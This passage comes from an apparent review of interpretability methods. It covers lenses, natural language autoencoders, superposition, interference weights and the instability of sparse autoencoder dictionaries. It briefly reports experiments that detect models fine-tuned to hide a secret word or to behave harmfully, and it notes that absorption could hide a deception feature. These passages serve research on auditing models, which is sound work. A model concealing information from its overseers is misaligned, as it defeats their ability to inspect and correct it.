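In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the slopes are calculated to reduce errors that build up over many layers. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, adopts this change. It also sorts the activations into clusters, calculates separate slopes for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found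 the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

The method may not suit every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, so perhaps they don't hold intermediate results in this form. Or the correction may help less than the Claude results suggest.

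### Descriptions in sentences

Words such as "nine" and "seven" still need interpreting. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, writes sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) built it from two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and writes a description, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. The text therefore takes the place of an SAE's latents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the objective as minimising the average of

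1 − cos(reconstruction, h)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers don't know what an activation really encodes, so they can't compare its description with the truth. Instead, they use a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from the description and measure how much of the original it recovers. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the reconstruction explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 per cent for Anthropic, which used five times as much data.

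This is a real check, but it can miss a lot. If a description gets the topic and style right but invents one detail, the score may barely change. The J-lens experiment suggests that a small share of the variance can strongly affect what a model says, and here a quarter or more of the variance is missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both models first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore sound sensible partly because the verbaliser starts out writing plausible summaries, whether or not the activation contains their content.

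Cases where the answer is known are therefore better tests. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference between their activations and those of the original model revealed the word in most cases. The method was less successful at detecting models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. On that task, it beat a test that used only the models' outputs, but it did not beat the best existing methods.

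*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could guess hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions evidently contain useful information that is missing from its direct answers. But the verbaliser that writes them is also a language model. If the activation encodes only that the writer leaves out articles, the verbaliser might infer the native language itself and describe it as though the network had already inferred it.

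An activation oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation, has the same problem. It also has no reconstructor, so researchers depend even more on testing it with questions whose answers they already know. Descriptions are safest when used as leads to check against other evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. NLAs helped Anthropic find the training data responsible, which people could then read directly.

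### Training a more readable network

The remaining option is to train a network that is easier to read, rather than look for a better way to read ordinary ones. Earlier attempts limited how many neurons could be active, but Bricken and colleagues found that the neurons still had several meanings. Weight-sparse training instead limits the connections between neurons by forcing most weights to be exactly zero.

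In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each neuron takes input from all 768 numbers in the residual stream, with a weight for each. If 99 per cent of those weights were zero, the neuron would use about eight of the numbers, and a researcher could trace each one to its source. A neuron with so few inputs also has fewer ways to combine unrelated things.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights were zero. For simple tasks, they found small circuits in which many neurons matched recognisable concepts. However, the models became less capable as their weights became sparser. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The zeros also don't save much computing time, because the chips that run language models are designed for full matrices and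 can't easily skip scattered zeros. A company would have to pay more for a weaker model, and studying that model wouldn't explain the one people already use.

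## Whether networks store more concepts than they have neurons

The usual case for a learned dictionary assumes that a network has to fit in more concepts than it has neurons. Discussions of superposition often run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- *Polysemantic neurons:* many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- *Compressed storage:* the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions.
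- *Compressed computation:* an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't imply either kind of compression, and a network can compress its features without having polysemantic neurons. Suppose three features share two dimensions of the residual stream, 120 degrees apart. An MLP layer could have three ReLU neurons, each aligned with one feature's direction. As long as the features appear one at a time, each neuron would respond to only one of them. Real MLP layers have enough neurons for this because they usually have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, each MLP layer has 12,288 neurons and the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

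### When sharing a dimension pays

The toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 are still the clearest demonstration that training can produce superposition. They gave small networks a list x of artificial features, each of which was either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter vector and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

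The loss was the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network added extra features as they became rarer, starting with the less important. At first it put them in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

One can work out when such a pair is worthwhile. Take two equally important features, A and B, and a single dimension. The network could give the dimension to A and always guess B's average value. Or it could store both as h = A − B, reading A from positive values and B from negative ones. If only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers both values exactly. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.3, then h is 0.5, and the network reads 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so each reading is 0.3 too low. If each feature is active with probability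 p, independently of the other, the average squared errors are

storing A only: p/3 − p²/4

storing both: p²/3

| Chance that each feature is active | Error when storing A only | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Storing both features is better whenever p is below 4/7. The advantage grows quickly as features become rarer, because sharing a dimension causes errors only when both are active.

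Researchers know how many features a toy model has because they chose them, but they have to estimate the number for a real model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does so by training an SAE and using Shannon entropy to measure how widely activity is spread over its latents. Eight equally active latents count as eight effective features, but if one latent accounts for nearly all the activity, the count is close to one. The network is in superposition if this count exceeds its number of neurons. The measure agreed well with the true number of features in toy models, but in a language model the SAE's faults affect the estimate. For example, an SAE that splits one concept into ten latents will make the network look more compressed than it is.

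### How much noise the overlaps cause

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose we draw two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them. Their dot product is then a single entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. In that many dimensions, we would have to draw roughly 100,000 random directions before expecting even one pair to have a dot product larger than 0.1 in size.

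The harder limit is on how many features can be active at once. Suppose k features are active, each at strength 1. Each adds a small overlap to the reading of every other feature, with a random sign. Because the signs partly cancel, the total grows with the square root of k:

noise ≈ √(k/d)

For d = 4,096 and k = 100, the noise is about 0.16, compared with a true reading of 1. Even noise this small can cause many errors if the network stores a large number of features. With a million stored features and a threshold of 0.5, there will be about 700 false positives along with the 100 active features. Raising the threshold to 0.78 leaves less than one false positive on average but misses about 8 of the 100 active features. With only 20 active features, the noise falls to 0.07, and a threshold of 0.5 produces almost no errors of either kind.

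This is only a rough guide, since networks don't choose directions at random. Overlap can help when features tend to occur together. If the directions for "beach" and "sand" overlap slightly, a mention of one raises the reading for the other, which is usually relevant too. The result also depends on what counts as one active feature. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. If each neuron wrote a separate, equally strong feature in a random direction, the noise would be several times larger than any one feature. Many of these neurons must therefore write related things, or write much more weakly than others.

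### Interference in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for this noise in a real but very small transformer, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

The simplest path through the model runs straight from the current token to the scores for the next one. The researchers multiplied the matrices along this path to get a "virtual weight" for every pair of tokens, the amount the first token directly adds to the score of the second. There are 16.8 million of these weights, but only about 2.1 million trained parameters determine them, so training can't adjust one weight without changing others.

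In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to predict the "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from "IN" on this path favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers call it an interference weight, a connection that is useless or harmful and exists only because so many others have to share the same few dimensions.

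The model tolerates such weights because most of them hardly matter. To measure this, the researchers estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is calculated with the model's probabilities p. For a weight that adds 2 to a single token's score, effectiveness is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.42 if the token has a 30 per cent chance of coming next, and 0.000002 if its chance is one in a million. The "utions" weight is large but about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because other paths have usually made that token very unlikely.

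The researchers then used a transcoder to replace the MLP's neurons with 4,096 latents and wrote out every connection in the model, about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from a training loss of around 3.3. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights lowered the loss on average, so tens of millions of useful connections remain, while the original model had only 2.9 million parameters. At least with this dictionary, separating the features did not shorten the description of the model, though Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would.

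The "utions" example is strong evidence for compressed storage and its drawbacks, and it doesn't depend on a dictionary, since tokens are units the model already has. It isn't evidence about compressed computation, because the path in this example bypasses the MLP.

### The argument against compression in MLP neurons

Linsefors accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doesn't expect it in MLP neurons. The claim about MLP neurons is for well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for this claim.

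One argument against superposition everywhere is that it would cause too much noise. A single noisy reading may be harmless, but a layer that computes with noisy readings passes its errors to the next layer. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, which Linsefors co-wrote, describes how to fit many small circuits into one larger network. The main source of error is that signals from active circuits leak into circuits that should be inactive, and the construction works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. If each of 36 layers freshly added the noise of 0.16 estimated earlier, and nothing removed it, the total would be 0.16 × √36, or 0.96, which is almost as large as the signal.

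Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than an MLP layer does, because it has to carry what every layer has written for later layers to use. An MLP layer's neurons only need to represent what that layer is computing. In Qwen3-8B, the neurons that write to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions 108 to 1.

A network could try to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile, because neurons that remove noise can't be used for other computation. This is the most speculative of the four reasons, since some correction needs no extra neurons. In the toy models, the ReLU that produced the output also removed small false readings. Whether a network needs more correction than that depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows for large models.

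When Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split a small model's weights into separately removable pieces, the MLP layers had fewer pieces in use than neurons. If those layers were computing more features than they had neurons, one would expect more pieces. But the decomposed model also predicted text noticeably worse than the original, so the decomposition may have missed some features. Rare features benefit most from superposition, and a method that penalizes the number of pieces is also most likely to drop those features.

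Elhage and colleagues found that toy models could compute absolute values for features in superposition, so compressed computation is at least possible. A toy model from 2025 seemed to go further and compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, because its loss was lower than it could have achieved by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to a noisy residual stream that mixed the inputs together and so changed the task. The model did better with more mixing, and its advantage disappeared without any. A surprisingly low loss is therefore not enough to prove that a model computes in superposition, though this result doesn't rule it out for large models.

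### Neurons that respond to several phrases

The best evidence against Linsefors's view comes from early layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which can use only k neurons, on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied k for more than 100 features. If a probe with one neuron detects French as well as a probe with hundreds, French may have its own neuron, but if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over many neurons.

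Many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated short phrases. The models represented the compound "social security", for example, with a combination of such neurons. Combinations can distinguish far more phrases than there are neurons, since 100 neurons form 161,700 groups of three. In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. Statistics on the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest.

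This is evidence of compressed computation as well as polysemantic neurons. A layer has to do some computation to recognise a two-word phrase, and language has many more common phrases than these models have neurons. But the models are small and old, with ungated neurons, so newer models may behave differently.

Polysemanticity can also be hard to distinguish from a badly chosen label. If a neuron responds to every politician's name but also to much else, it may be combining unrelated concepts, or it may be detecting political content in general. Cammarata's rereading of the vision models relied on identifying such labeling mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues also said they couldn't conclusively show that any neuron had only one meaning.

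### Judging neurons by what they write

Sparse probing starts from what makes a neuron respond. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output, using the J-lens to translate output vectors into words. The two approaches can give very different results, as their "John" neuron illustrates. Its triggers, a password cracker and a Gospel author, have almost nothing in common, so the neuron seems polysemantic when judged by them alone. But it pushes the model towards the same word in both cases.

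If a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts, its output vector might favour both "John" and "Colorado". A question about the Gospel of John would then also push the model towards Colorado, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. This should happen often if an MLP layer represents its features as overlapping combinations of neurons, because each neuron would belong to several unrelated combinations. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

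This result counts against compressed computation more directly than any of Linsefors's four reasons, and it doesn't contradict the older observation about triggers. But the result depends on what counts as one concept. "John" refers here to two different things, and the neuron doesn't distinguish between them, so the model has to get that information from elsewhere. And if a neuron wrote "John" together with a feature that has no name, the J-lens could miss that feature.

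Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers the old objection that neurons in different layers aren't comparable. This doesn't show how many features a network stores, but stable meaning makes compressed storage easier to study. If the direction for "John" were different in every layer, researchers would need a new dictionary for each one.

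### More facts than neurons

Linsefors discusses the objection that language models seem to need superposition because they store far more facts than they have neurons. This objection would be serious if each fact needed its own neuron.

Shone and Dunlap's third finding was that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. To answer a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, a model might use neurons for the Bible, for authorship and for the name John, each of which also helps with many other facts. This suggests that a modest number of readable neurons could store a huge number of facts by being used in different combinations.

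The number of weights limits how many facts a network can store. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments found language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, which requires a number of parameters proportional to F log F for F facts. The logarithm appears because choosing one of F answers takes log₂ F bits, or about 20 bits for a million possible answers. Each neuron in Qwen3-8B has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so at just one bit per weight, it would have room for about 600 such facts.

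Garcia and colleagues also show how to build an MLP that stores facts at this rate without any training. They treat it as a Hebbian memory, an old design in which every association is added to the same shared weights. In its simplest form, if kᵢ is the vector for a question and vᵢ the vector for its answer, the weights are

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ returns v₁ plus some noise, which is small if the questions' vectors barely overlap. This works even if no individual neuron means anything. A network can therefore store more facts than it has neurons, whether or not those neurons are readable. Only experiments on trained models can show whether they store facts in readable neurons.

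### What is left for a dictionary to do

The evidence is strongest for compressed storage. Many neurons have unrelated triggers, although that matters less if each neuron writes only one thing. Compressed computation is the least settled of the three claims. It looks likely for short phrases in the early layers of older models, but unlikely for most of the neurons that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The argument for training a sparse autoencoder is stronger for the residual stream than for MLP neurons. Even in the residual stream, researchers may not need to learn the whole dictionary. The 442,368 output vectors of Qwen3-8B's MLP neurons already form a list of directions much longer than the residual stream's number of dimensions, and the model determines how strongly to use each one. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, which suggests that this list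 can be practical to use. However, it covers only what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. The stream also contains token embeddings and information that attention has brought in from other tokens, and neither comes with a ready-made set of units like the neurons.

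## Whether there is one correct dictionary of features

If an SAE's latents are the network's own units, training another SAE on the same activations should recover them. Researchers have tried this with different random seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, and each change altered many of the latents, but not all.

### Training again with a different seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

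The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. It chose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity between directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The researchers ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

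Only 42 per cent of the latents met this standard. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap between SAEs was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

These figures are lower than we would expect if the dictionary listed the network's own units, but they are far above chance. The vectors in this experiment have 768 dimensions, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The network and the data clearly determine part of the dictionary.

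At least some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded mainly to punctuation. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no sign that the legal-text latent was missing.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that training was robust to the seed, even though changing the seed also changed the training data. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAEs in that paper were smaller and used a ReLU with an L1 penalty. In their own tests, SAEs of this older design were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

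In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents 96 times on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Further training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

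Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for their being active less often. Many unstable latents seemed to track fragments of spelling, and 39 per cent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

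The directions of the unstable latents were also concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, which was much the same for every seed. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many small sets of directions can describe positions in the same plane, and the seed affects which set an SAE learns. In such cases the plane is the reproducible unit, which supports the argument for studying subspaces. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

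### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A latent might reappear with every seed and still depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by moving latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

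Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one can show whether the smaller SAE missed a concept. Suppose the concept is present at strength 1. If the smaller SAE has no latent for it, the added latent reduces the error from 1 to 0. Otherwise the concept is counted twice and reconstructed at strength 2, which raises the error from 0 to 1. Leask and colleagues found some latents that reduced the error and others that raised it. Their SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents like these tended to improve the smaller SAE, so it had missed some concepts altogether.

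To test whether latents can be broken down further, the researchers trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the entries for one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The entries resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

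The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the latents in large ones are composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. An overlap between "Einstein" and "scientist" also doesn't prove that the network builds one from the other, since related concepts may simply have similar directions.

The sparsity objective gives good reason to expect composite latents, which each represent a combination of features. To represent objects that vary in five colours and four shapes, an SAE can use nine latents and activate two for each object, or use 20 latents, one for every combination, and activate only one. A larger dictionary has room for all 20, and the sparsity penalty favours them, but they would no longer show that colour and shape vary independently.

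### Latents that stay silent when their concept is present

Sparsity also causes absorption, as when a latent for "Lily" takes over the work of the one for female names. The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the token "snake" is the sum of a direction s for words that start with S and a direction n for snakes:

h = s + n

The directions s and n each have length 1 and are at right angles. Separate latents use two active entries, while a single snake latent along s + n uses one. The single latent also reduces an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.4, the length of s + n.

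For this to work, the first-letter latent has to switch off. The encoder can easily do this by computing s · h − n · h, which is 1 for other words that start with S and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. They then found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S but didn't fire on "short", which had its own latent.

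The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the first letter, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's tendency to name the right letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no SAE's first-letter latents performed as well as linear probes.

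Feature splitting is usually less harmful than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", which together still covered the concept. A researcher can detect this because a probe that uses both latents does much better than a probe that uses one. With absorption, the missing cases may be spread over latents for hundreds of individual words. Absorption could also affect a latent for deception, which would then fail to activate on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents.

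Feature absorption probably isn't the main reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, although researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream, not on MLP outputs.

### Too few active latents, or too many

Researchers often treat the number of active latents as a free choice, where fewer latents make the code easier to read and more improve reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that there is a correct number, and that an SAE with a different number learns the wrong features.

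Suppose a network has two features, A and B, at right angles to each other. A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, always at strength 1. An SAE has two latents, but only one can be active at a time. The latents could point along A and B, or each could tilt 22.5 degrees towards the other.

| Features present | Squared error, correct directions | Squared error, tilted directions |
|---|---|---|
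| A | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The tilted latents have the lower average error, so training would prefer them even though neither is a feature of the network.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents reached an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. With 11 active latents, the SAE recovered the true features. When features tend not to occur together, the latents pick up negative amounts of them, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. The researchers also proved that training moves away from the true dictionary whenever the limit is too low. This undermines the usual way of ranking SAE designs, by reconstruction at the same sparsity, because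 a method that found the true features could rank below one that mixed them up.

Allowing too many active latents can be just as damaging to feature recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic test with 128 known features, in which they counted a feature as recovered if a latent aligned with it at 0.9 or above. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with K = 20 active latents but only 23.4 per cent with K = 50.

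Nobody knows how many latents should be active per token in an SAE trained on a real language model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detected known concepts from a few latents most accurately when about 200 were active per token, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100. They also propose a check that needs no labels, the average overlap between the latents' directions. This overlap rises sharply when too few latents are allowed to be active, because many latents then include the same extra features. But it is often nearly flat over a wide range of settings, so it is more useful for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

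There may be no single best limit on how many latents can be active at once. In Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents with roughly 25 to 100 active, depending on the layer. A higher limit also makes the latents less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the limit, K, from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5 to 12 per cent. An SAE with too low a limit might therefore pass the seed test by learning the same mixtures every time.

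### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation vector, and *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the usual measures make this error look small. In an example from the replies, a hypothetical model's loss rises from 2 to 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and to 13 when zeros replace them. By this measure, the SAE recovers 10 of the 11 units of loss that zeroing adds, or 91 per cent. But loss becomes harder to reduce as models improve, so a model with a loss of 3 may be far less capable than one with a loss of 2.

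Bushnaq prefers to measure an SAE as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4, by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the original model has with the SAE inserted. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3, for instance, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.3 makes the model equivalent to one trained with 10 per cent of the compute, and an SAE that raises it by 0.6 makes it equivalent to one trained with 1 per cent. The SAE from Gao and colleagues kept the equivalent of 10 per cent, the best result Bushnaq knew of, and he guessed that most SAEs kept between 1 and 10 per cent, or less. These figures are for an SAE at a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several SAEs, which could degrade the model further.

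This measure better shows how much an SAE misses, because an SAE could fail to capture most of a model's features and still raise the average loss only slightly. But it is harder to calculate, since researchers need to know how loss falls with compute for similar models, and it doesn't identify what is missing. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the error into features absent from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activations can predict, and nonlinear error. A larger dictionary could add the absent features, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the other two kinds of error.

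A low error wouldn't prove that a dictionary was correct, either. As Bushnaq notes, the network's own axes reconstruct every activation perfectly.

### A network that uses two dictionaries

Bushnaq also questions whether there is a correct dictionary to find. A model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Its calculations would read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, but only the furriness direction to predict allergies. The model uses both variables, and each is an ordinary direction.

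But the elephant direction is a sum of attributes, so a dictionary that included both at full strength would count everything twice. If the dictionary contained only animals, the allergy calculation would seem to depend on every furry animal separately, and if it contained only attributes, a single fact about elephants would seem to depend on all 50 attributes.

One reader objected that the attributes are the real units, because this model could not represent an elephant independently of its attributes. Bushnaq replied that a list of attributes would still make the calculations about elephants very hard to recognise. The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how often trained networks work this way. If they often do, researchers would do better to start with the calculations and work out the features from them, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they split a network's weights into pieces.

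### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

SAE developers have tried to fix these faults by changing the training. Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries greatly reduced one of them, absorption, but did not eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that reproducibility varied a good deal between them.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
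|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed activations better had fewer stable latents. HierarchicalTopK, which is trained to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once, fell between the extremes.

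Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling latents from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. But this requires training several SAEs to get one, and the final training made some latents less reproducible again, perhaps because unstable directions help with reconstruction.

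*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Group Bias Adaptation, which divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target for how often its latents fire, such as on 10 per cent of tokens for one group and 0.1 per cent for another. During training, it makes a latent harder to activate if it fires too often and easier if it fires too rarely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the resulting latents were more consistent across runs than those of TopK SAEs.

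Chen and colleagues proved that the correct dictionary is essentially unique under certain conditions. One is that any two features rarely occur together, which excludes "snake" and "starts with S", because "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". The method isn't fully automatic, because its results depend on the target frequencies it is given. In a synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, it recovered all 128 features when those frequencies covered the right range, but only five when they didn't.

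It can be hard to tell whether a new SAE design is an improvement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four versions of a nested SAE with three seeds each. On several standard benchmark metrics, a different version scored best with each seed.

### Useful without being unique

Many researchers have stopped expecting a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) designed tests of how well SAE latents let researchers explain and control a particular behaviour. These tests don't require the latents to match the network's true features.

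This is reasonable for claims about what a latent does. If changing a latent for code errors alters the model's behaviour as predicted, it doesn't matter much that another SAE lacks that latent. But it rules out one of the most ambitious uses of SAEs, reading through a complete list of features to conclude that a model has no dangerous ones. With a different seed or a larger dictionary, the list might have included one.

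### The same test for probes and neurons

Retraining a regularised linear probe on the same data gives the same direction, but changing the data can give a different one. Suppose the texts with a concept are also longer in one dataset, so the difference between the two groups' means is (1, 0.5), where the first number measures the concept and the second measures length. In another dataset they are shorter by the same amount, giving (1, −0.5). The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.6, so they would fail the standard Paulo and Belrose set for SAE latents, even though each might classify new texts from its own dataset perfectly.

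The choice of labels also matters. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They computed directions for the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two, because earlier research had found that the model uses this information. They call the choice of attributes crucial, and many other choices are possible. A probe's direction is therefore unique only for a given question and set of examples, although researchers can at least see those choices and argue about them.

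Neurons pass the seed test automatically, because the trained network fixes them. This makes results easy to check, but it isn't evidence that neurons mean anything. If someone rotated a layer's axes at random and published the rotation, everyone could use the same directions, but they would still be arbitrary. A closer equivalent of the seed test for neurons would be to retrain the network itself and look for neurons with the same roles. Failing to find them would be hard to interpret, because two networks can learn to do the same task in different ways, each with meaningful neurons.

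## How to tell a real unit from an artefact of the method

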